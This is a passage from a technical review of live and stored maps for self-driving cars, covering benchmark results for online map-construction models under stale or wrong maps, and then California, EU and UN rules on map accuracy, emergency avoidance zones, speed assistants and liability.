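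The best score for cameras alone is therefore 40.3. ReSMap does better because it also receives a satellite image of the place, which is a kind of old map. Kim's group acknowledges that repainting or construction after the photograph would weaken it. On unseen roads in Argoverse 2, MapTracker scored 71.3, and ReSMap scored 75.8 using satellite images taken years before or after the drives. Scores evidently depend heavily on the dataset. The satellite images helped much less on Argoverse 2, probably in part because it has about four times as many training frames.

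The satellite image was most useful when cameras failed. With the front camera blacked out, MapTracker's score fell from 40.3 to 23.0, and with all six blacked out it drew almost nothing correctly. A version of ReSMap without memory of earlier frames still scored 40.1 with no cameras. A car with no working cameras should not continue its trip, since it would have no camera view of traffic, but a map of the road's edges could help it stop in a sensible place.

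It is hard to say what a score of 40 means for driving. MapTracker's 40 is the average of 46 for crossings, 45 for road boundaries and 30 for lane dividers. A divider behind the car on the far side of the road also counts as much as the one beside its wheels. A car could therefore drive well with a low score, or badly with a high one, depending on whether the errors fell on lines it needed.

Range is a clearer limit, because the standard area reaches 30 m ahead of the car. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², a car can stop within 30 m only from 48 km/h or less, even if it reacts instantly. At 50 m the limit is 62 km/h. A car that first detects a closed lane on its live map at those distances has to be driving slowly or brake hard.

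### Adding an ordinary navigation map

*NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an SD map would help. The group, led from Mercedes-Benz's North American research arm, took only road lines from the free map OpenStreetMap. NavMapFusion is a diffusion model, like many image generators. It starts from random lines and removes the randomness in steps, guided at each step by the camera features and the SD map. The model is meant to become more certain of a line where the map and the cameras agree, and to treat the map's version as noise where they conflict.

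All of these scores come from roads kept out of training:

| Area | Without a map | With an SD map |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 30 m | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 80 × 40 m | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| 100 × 50 m | 22.4 | 26.6 |
| 120 × 60 m | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| 150 × 75 m | 6.1 | 9.6 |

(The thresholds are looser from the third row on, which raises the scores there.) Close to the car, the map added nothing because the cameras already had a good view. Further out, where each row of pixels covers metres of road, the map raised the score by half or more.

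The group then gave the model wrong maps in the 100 m area. With the SD map of a different real place, the score dropped from 26.6 to 17.8. A model of the same type with no map scored 22.4, so the wrong map was worse than none. A map taken from a random point, often nowhere near a road, lowered the score less, to 20.1, possibly because a realistic wrong map is harder to reject than an absurd one.

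The model probably learned to copy the map because the map was always right during training. Copying always reduced the error, and checking the map against the camera images brought no benefit. Monninger's group retrained the model with the map of another place in 10% of cases. Copying now sometimes increased the error, so the model learned to use the map only where the images supported it. It then scored 24.7 with a correct map and 24.0 with a wrong one. Even with a wrong map every time, it scored better than the 22.4 achieved with no map, which suggests that part of the gain comes from the altered design or training rather than the map's contents.

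The retrained model scored 1.9 points lower than the first when the map was correct. If a share *s* of places has a wrong map, the first model averages about 26.6 − 8.8*s* and the retrained one 24.7 − 0.7*s*. The two are equal when *s* is about 23%, far more than anyone expects to be out of date. A company choosing by average score would therefore keep the first model, which copies the map. But the average is a poor basis for this choice, because that model's errors are concentrated where the map is wrong and the car has only its live sensing to correct it.

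Missing roads caused similar trouble. When the researchers deleted more than about 70% of the map's lines, the original model did worse than with no map. Training on maps with 10% of the lines deleted largely fixed this. In one night scene, the model left out a side road that was missing from the SD map, but the map may not be to blame, because the version without a map missed the same road.

### Adding an old HD map

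An old HD map is easier to copy than an SD map because it contains the lines that the model has to draw. MapEX, from Sun and colleagues, puts each line of the old map into one slot as 20 points and a type, and leaves the other slots for lines the map lacks. In training, it matches an old line to its real counterpart only if the two are within a metre of each other on average.

To imitate outdated maps, the group deleted half the crossings and dividers from correct ones, added some false crossings and bent the whole map slightly. MapEX scored 85.9 with these maps, against 61.4 for the underlying model with cameras alone. But the old map without cameras scored 73.3 after the network had corrected it, so much of the gain came directly from the map. Real roadworks also move kerbs, but the simulation kept every road boundary, apart from the bending, and MapEX scored 99 on boundaries.

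The group also tried adding a change detector. If the detector found no change, the software output the old map as it was, and otherwise it output the model's drawing. In a test where half the maps were exact and half heavily altered, this scored 93.0, compared with 93.1 for MapEX alone. Sun's group concluded that the model recognizes an accurate map by itself. That may be true when maps are either perfect or badly damaged, but a real old map is mostly right, with perhaps one crossing moved. Such a change is much harder to notice, and detectors score low on real crosswalk changes. The result is therefore weak evidence that a car can do without a detector.

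*Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), mainly from the Chinese ride-hailing company Ruqi Mobility with the carmaker GAC, focused on the mix of training conditions. In half of the training cases the model received only camera images. In 30% it also received its own drawings from earlier frames, and in the remaining 20% it received those drawings and an HD map. The researchers moved about half of the map's lines by up to 6 m in each direction, so the map was never fully reliable.

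| Training | Score with a map | Score without a map |
|---|---|---|
| Always with an HD map | 82.9 | 16.6 |
| Mixed conditions | 80.9 | 74.0 |

The model that was always trained with a map was almost useless without one. Mixed training lowered the score by two points but removed nearly all of that dependence. The researchers then tested map errors that were not in the training data. Shifting the whole map by up to 3 m, as a localization error would, reduced the score to 77.0, and shifts of up to 9 m reduced it to 74.6. Deleting up to ten lines lowered the score by 3.1 points, while adding up to ten false ones lowered it by only 0.4. In all of these tests, the model did at least as well with the wrong map as with no map.

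These nuScenes figures come from the original test roads, though, which may inflate both the scores and the models' apparent ability to handle a wrong map, because a model that remembers a street can check the map against its memory as well as the cameras. In *D2HDMap*, Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) at Nissan tested the Uni-PrevPredMap design on unseen roads. It scored 80.7 with an exact HD map and 38.4 when they removed the map, a loss of 42 points compared with about 7 on the original roads. They suspect "shortcut learning", in which the model memorizes answers instead of learning to work them out. Even without the map, it scored slightly higher than the best camera-only model in their comparison. The test did not include a wrong map.

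Nissan's remedy is to give the model only the centre line of each lane, which it does not have to draw and so cannot copy into its answer. The model scored 44.8 with the centre lines and 37.8 without them, a much smaller dependence on the input. But centre lines give little information about crossings, and the model scored 22 on these, against 33 for the best camera-only model.

Position errors quickly erased the benefit. With typical errors of 0.5 m in position and 2.5 degrees in heading, the score fell to 35.1, below the 37.8 for no map, even though the group had trained the model with such errors. The same errors also displaced the model's record of its earlier drawings, so the misplaced centre lines were not the only cause of the drop. The heading error was also large compared with the 1.5 degrees the Ford group allowed on freeways and the 0.5 degrees it allowed on local streets.

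### Real changes

Nearly all of these experiments use invented map errors. To check whether that matters, Bateman and colleagues at Nuro trained models on many kinds of simulated error, then tested them on real changes from several years of the company's driving. A substantial gap remained between performance on simulated errors and on real changes, which they say "limits the utility" of current models of this kind.

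Wild and colleagues argue that scripted edits miss how real changes occur together. A crew that adds a turning lane, for instance, also moves the dividers, narrows the adjacent lanes and may shift the crossing. A script that deletes lines at random produces an unrealistic street layout, and Lambert and Hays's map-only models had learned to spot such edits.

*M3TR* instead simulates an old map by removing all elements of certain types, such as every divider, from a correct map, so whatever is left always agrees with the sensor data. According to the paper, real changes are easy to sort into such cases. But the method never produces a line that remains on the map after it has gone from the road, and models that copy the old map handle this error worst.

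Peng's group also tested the model with a realistic but wrong map, made by flipping the correct one left to right. In the published examples, the model's drawing followed the real road. The group gives pictures but no scores for this test, and says it does not establish robustness in the real world. It also says no public benchmark pairs sensor data with maps that have gone out of date naturally. The maps that Wild's group redrew for Argo's real changes come close to this, but there are few of them.

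### Lines that flicker

mAP judges each frame separately, so a model can score well while its lines come and go. Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Under Scrutiny*, compared 42 models and variants on pairs of nearby frames. For each line they checked whether the model drew it in both frames, how far it moved and whether its shape changed, and combined these into a stability score out of 100. A line that appears in one frame and not in the other scores at most half.

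Accuracy and stability were largely independent. MapQR scored 66.4 for accuracy and 77.8 for stability, while StreamMapNet was slightly less accurate at 63.3 but much steadier at 91.9. Memory of earlier frames does not always improve both. Adding it to a model called MapTR raised accuracy from 44.1 to 51.3 but lowered stability from 71.6 to 66.6. The stability score also has a weakness, because a model gets a perfect consistency score on a line that it misses every time.

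Flicker matters because the planner works from each new drawing. In an example from Shan's group, a car is overtaking when the divider ahead disappears from its map, and the car steers towards the kerb. At ten frames a second, a line that vanishes for three frames is missing for 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m. Averaging over more frames would hide the gap, but it would also delay the car's response to a line that really has changed. A stored map does not flicker, but all its lines can jump at once if the car's position estimate does.

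### The road ahead

Memory also mostly improves the map behind the car, where it is less useful, because the earlier frames mainly show road that the car has already passed. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AMap*, scored the areas ahead of and behind the car separately. Without memory, MapTracker scored about 69 in both directions. With memory, it gained more than nine points behind the car, reaching 78.9, but less than one point ahead, reaching 70.0.

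To find out whether this matters, the group hid parts of the drawn map from software that predicts where other road users will go. Hiding everything ahead raised the average error of the best predicted path by about 10%, from 0.386 m to 0.423 m, while hiding everything behind raised it by less than 1%. To improve the map ahead, they trained a single-frame model to imitate a larger one that had access to future frames, which are available in recordings but not while driving. This raised the score ahead only from 69.3 to 70.2. Unlike memory, a stored map can show road that the car hasn't reached.

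Deliberate changes to a car's surroundings can also mislead live mapping, as Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*.

### What the scores leave out

None of these papers reports a closed-loop driving test that compares a correct HD map, a stale one and a live one. In such a test, the software's own steering and braking determine what the car meets next, so the test can show whether a misplaced line causes a collision. mAP does not measure crashes. A model could gain ten points by drawing side streets better without preventing a crash, and misplacing the kerb that the car is about to hit might lower its score by only one point.

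A useful test would run the same software over the same routes with each kind of map and count collisions, lane departures and needless stops. The routes would need to include roads that have actually changed, as well as many unchanged streets, where an old map is still correct and a car that relies on it less may drive worse.

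## Legal duties to keep maps accurate in California and Europe

California does not require a self-driving car to carry a map, but a company that uses one must keep it current. The rules set no figure for how accurate the map must be. In 2026 the state rewrote the duty to keep maps current, and a new rule took effect that lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. The EU sets an accuracy figure, but it applies to the speed-limit assistants in ordinary new cars, not to robotaxis.

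### California's mapping rule

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what a company must certify to get the permit it needs to deploy self-driving cars outside a test programme. A DMV markup of changes to the article shows that companies used to certify that they "will make available updates" to mapping information continually, to reflect changes in the physical environment. They now certify that they have "established processes" for providing those updates. The processes must, "when appropriate", consider reliable public information, which could include a road agency's feed of lane closures.

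The new wording is firmer in one way, because the process has to exist when the company applies. But the company is only promising a process, so it could comply and still have a wrong map on a given day. The rule also sets no deadline for correcting a map entry. It does set one for changes in traffic law, requiring a company to update its driving system by the date they take effect. If a city lowers a street's speed limit by ordinance from 1 March, the cars must be ready that day, but if a crew repaints the lanes on the same date, the company only has to update its map on a "continual basis".

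The rules are stricter for cars that people own or lease. The company may not let such a car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed every released update, including map updates. This doesn't help with a road change that the company hasn't noticed, because there is no update to install.

California now allows driverless lorries, but staff who choose a detour for one may not rely only on commercial mapping programs that leave out the legal limits for that type of vehicle. Even if a map is accurate for cars, a route based on it could include a bridge that is too low for a lorry.

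The 2026 text also dropped construction zones from its examples of conditions that a company should disclose if its cars can't handle them. The list is open-ended, so the duty to disclose them remains. The timing was awkward, though, because the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways over work zones that November.

The California DMV can limit a company's fleet and the roads, hours or weather in which it operates, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Waymo listed its map as defective equipment after the Phoenix pole collision, so a map defect could presumably lead to such a suspension.

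The rule on crash recorders requires cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. It seems to have a gap, though, because it doesn't explicitly require them to record which version of the map they were using. Without that record, investigators would find it hard to tell an outdated map from a sensing failure.

### Emergency zones

The power to clear an area comes from a state law, section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026. FindLaw publishes the text. It covers vehicles with no human operator on board, and works like this:

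1. A dispatcher, police officer or other emergency official sends the company a message with a location and a duration. The location can be an address, a junction or a set of coordinates.
2. The company works out which roads on its map the message covers.
3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. Each car receives the zone and plans around it, or drives out if it is already inside.
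5. The zone ends at the stated time unless an official extends it.

The two-minute limit covers only the company's part, up to the third step. The law sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. The California DMV describes the rule more broadly in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under that description, cars may not enter the zone during the incident, and any car inside must leave. For a violation, the company can lose part or all of its permit, depending on the circumstances.

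A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so a robotaxi that was well away from a fire when the message arrived could be beside it when the direction goes out. The zone also has no effect on a car that doesn't receive it. If 1% of a 1,000-car fleet is briefly out of contact, ten cars will keep driving by the old map. The DMV requires a redundant communications network, but an emergency can disable several networks at once, as the San Francisco blackout may have done. A car therefore still has to recognize fire engines and hoses with its own sensors.

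A car that misses an extension to an avoidance zone can drive back towards the fire, while missing an early cancellation does little harm because the car only avoids an open street. A sensible design would therefore keep the zone active past its end time until the car can check with the company.

The zone can also be the wrong shape, because an emergency covers an area but an address marks only a point. The law sets no default radius, so if the official doesn't give one, the company has to guess. Cars inside the zone also need a way out. The map shows every exit, but finding out which are clear takes live sensing or a person on the scene.

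For such cases, the law requires remote staff who can stop a car or move it as an official directs, and who answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. During the blackout, emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. According to Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the fire department had also complained about dozens of incidents in 2023, and it supported the bill. The California State Assembly (2024) calls the zones "opt-in". An agency must tell a company it wants to use them, and the company then has 30 business days to set up the connection.

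### How Europe's speed assistants combine camera and map

Since July 2024, carmakers have had to fit intelligent speed assistance (ISA) to every new car sold in the EU. ISA shows the driver the current speed limit and, if the car exceeds it, either warns the driver or holds the car's speed down. The driver can override ISA or switch it off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. Carmakers may use a camera, roadside signals, a map or a combination of these, but the regulation describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and a digital map as "the preferred option with the greatest reliability".

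One reason to combine cameras and maps is that many signs that set a speed limit show no number. In Belgium, the sign at the edge of a town normally means 50 km/h, but in some places it means 30. The sign marking the end of the town means 90 or 70, depending on the region. A camera can recognize the sign, but the software needs to know where the car is to work out the limit. A map alone fails when a crew puts up a temporary sign.

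The approval process tests each of these abilities:

- **Signs missing from the map.** Testers put up at least three different number signs that are not in the car's map. The car must show the right limit no later than two seconds after passing each one. The stated purpose is to make sure that cars recognize temporary signs at roadworks.
- **Signs without numbers.** The car must also work out the limit from at least three of these.
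- **A long drive.** Over about 400 km, the car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. At least 15% of the route must be in darkness.
- **Map quality.** A carmaker that uses a map must assess whether its data is reliable throughout the EU, and testers review the paperwork.

With a 90% threshold, a car can be wrong for 40 km of a 400 km drive and still pass. Testers also exclude hidden, missing or ambiguous signs unless the carmaker asks to include them.

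Carmakers must keep the system this reliable for 14 years after they build the car. They must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. If 2% of the road network changes its speed limit each year, a car with annual updates has the wrong limit stored for at most about 2% of roads. At that rate, if the owner stops updating after seven years, the share reaches about 13% by the time the car is 14, which is too high for the map alone to meet the 90% standard. The regulation requires the owner's manual to explain that updates are necessary, but it does not require the owner to install them.

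### A temporary 50 sign on a road mapped at 80

A map may record a rural road's limit as 80 km/h when the car's camera reads a 50 km/h sign that a crew has put up for a week of roadworks. The regulation has no general rule for settling such conflicts, but the car should follow the sign, because it sets the legal limit and the camera's information is seconds old, while the map's may be a year old. A car that ignored the sign would fail the first approval test.

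The camera is also probably right. Suppose that one in 200 stretches of road mapped at 80 has a 50 sign, that the camera reads 95% of these signs correctly, and that it wrongly reports a 50 sign on one in 1,000 of the other stretches. Over 200,000 stretches, it correctly reports 950 signs and wrongly reports 199, so a reported 50 sign is real about 83% of the time.

The consequences of each error support the same conclusion. If the camera is wrong, the driver gets a needless warning, but if the map is wrong, the car may pass a road crew at 80 km/h. With hard braking at 8 m/s², a car at 50 km/h stops in about 12 m. A car braking from 80 km/h is still doing about 62 km/h after the same distance.

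Even when the car follows the sign instead of the map, it responds late. It has two seconds to recognize the sign and another 1.5 to start slowing, and a car that limits its speed automatically may slow by no more than 3 m/s². At these limits, a car going 80 km/h travels about 78 m before it begins to slow and another 50 m before it reaches 50 km/h. If the map already included the temporary limit, the car could slow down before the sign.

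In other conflicts, the car should follow the map. If the camera reads a sign that belongs to an exit road, the map can show that the car isn't taking that exit. If the camera finds no sign, the car should keep the stored limit. The end of the roadworks is harder to handle, because a lorry may hide the sign that lifts the limit. The safer choice is to keep to 50 until the camera finds another sign or the car turns onto a different road, although drivers will find this annoying.

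### What road tests found

In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, drove three cars about 4,500 miles over three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. It measured accuracy over distance, as the EU does, and also at each change of limit. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the best and worst results:

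| Car | Right by distance | Right at each change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The MG would just pass the EU's distance test, since it had the wrong speed limit for 8.7% of the distance, but it got 25.7% of the changes in limit wrong. Its errors must therefore have fallen on short stretches or ended partway along them. Drivers most need help when the limit changes, so Thatcham wants regulators to test those changes directly.

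All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) reports Thatcham's warning that a false reading can make a car brake or accelerate suddenly if its cruise control follows the reading. Rejecting any number that isn't a legal limit in that country would be an easy fix.

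The published results don't separate camera errors from map errors. Three cars is also a small sample, though Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, has moved towards Thatcham's approach. Its draft *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024) awarded one set of points for scoring above 80% by distance and another for scoring above 80% by event, over at least 2,000 km of public roads. On Thatcham's figures, the BMW would have earned both sets and the MG only the first. The ratings are voluntary, and a car with a poor one can still be sold.

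### Rules for fully driverless vehicles

The speed-assistance rules have little effect on robotaxis, because carmakers may let ISA switch itself off while an automated system controls the car's speed. Driverless vehicles have separate approval rules, which in the EU date from 2022 (Regulation (EU) 2022/1426). On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for them (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). These consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel global technical regulation.

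According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global version requires a company to run a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after release. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. These duties are general and don't set a target like the EU's 90%, so a company whose vehicles rely on a map has to address map errors in its own safety case.

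Two voluntary standards describe how to build such an argument. UL 4600, from the US standards body UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with the situation. A stale map is a good example, since the map file is intact and the software reads it correctly, but the road has changed. For a robotaxi's map, the argument might make three claims:

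1. The map was right when the company released it. The evidence could be a comparison with a more precise survey.
2. The company finds and corrects changes quickly. The evidence could be the measured time from repainting to correction.
3. The car stays safe until then. The evidence could be test drives in which engineers delete or move map entries and check what the car does.

The argument has to rest mainly on the third claim, because change detectors still miss many real changes. Testing that claim would also have been the most likely way to expose Waymo's problem with poles in alleys.

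Neither standard is law by itself. California comes close to requiring them, because safety cases there must cover topics including the "safety of the intended function" and follow "relevant standards and best practices". But the DMV names no standard, so a company can argue that it followed a different one.

| Text | Status | What it requires for maps |
|---|---|---|
| California's deployment rules | Law | A process for continual updates |
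| California Vehicle Code, section 38751 | Law | Emergency zones sent to the fleet within two minutes |
| EU speed-assistance regulation | Law | Yearly updates, and a check that the data is reliable |
| UN Regulation 185 | Law in countries that apply it | A safety case for the whole driving system |
| Euro NCAP rating | Voluntary | Points for accurate speed limits |
| UL 4600 and ISO 21448 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |

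### Who answers for a wrong map

Regulators hold the vehicle's manufacturer responsible, which in California means the company with the permit. The company certifies the mapping process and receives the notice when police report a traffic violation. It also has to prove that it can pay damages for collisions its vehicles cause. It keeps these duties even if it buys the map from a supplier. The DMV can refuse a permit if an act or omission by a contractor makes the cars unreasonably dangerous.

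In Europe, the carmaker is responsible to the approval authority for the reliability of a speed assistant, but the driver remains responsible for obeying the limit. A driver who does 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone because the map is out of date still gets the fine.

These rules place few duties on road authorities. The EU regulation measures a car against the legal limit and the signs on the road, but doesn't require the authority to tell map companies about changes. Companies in California must consider reliable public information, but the rule doesn't require cities to publish any. National or state law determines whether an authority has to pay when a missing or misleading sign contributes to a crash.

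Whether an injured person can recover money from the map supplier is less settled. The closest US precedent comes from aviation. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, which had published a chart for landing at an airport in Alaska. The procedure reproduced on the chart was defective, and an aircraft crashed into a mountain. The court treated the chart as a product and held Jeppesen liable, even though the government had designed the procedure. The same reasoning could apply to an HD map, which is also a technical tool that its user has to trust. A supplier could reply that a car, unlike a pilot in cloud, has sensors that can check the map. No court appears to have decided this for a self-driving car.

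The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can hold the maker of a defective component liable alongside the carmaker. It also covers some digital services that a product depends on, such as a stream of traffic data for navigation, so it probably covers map updates. It applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it.
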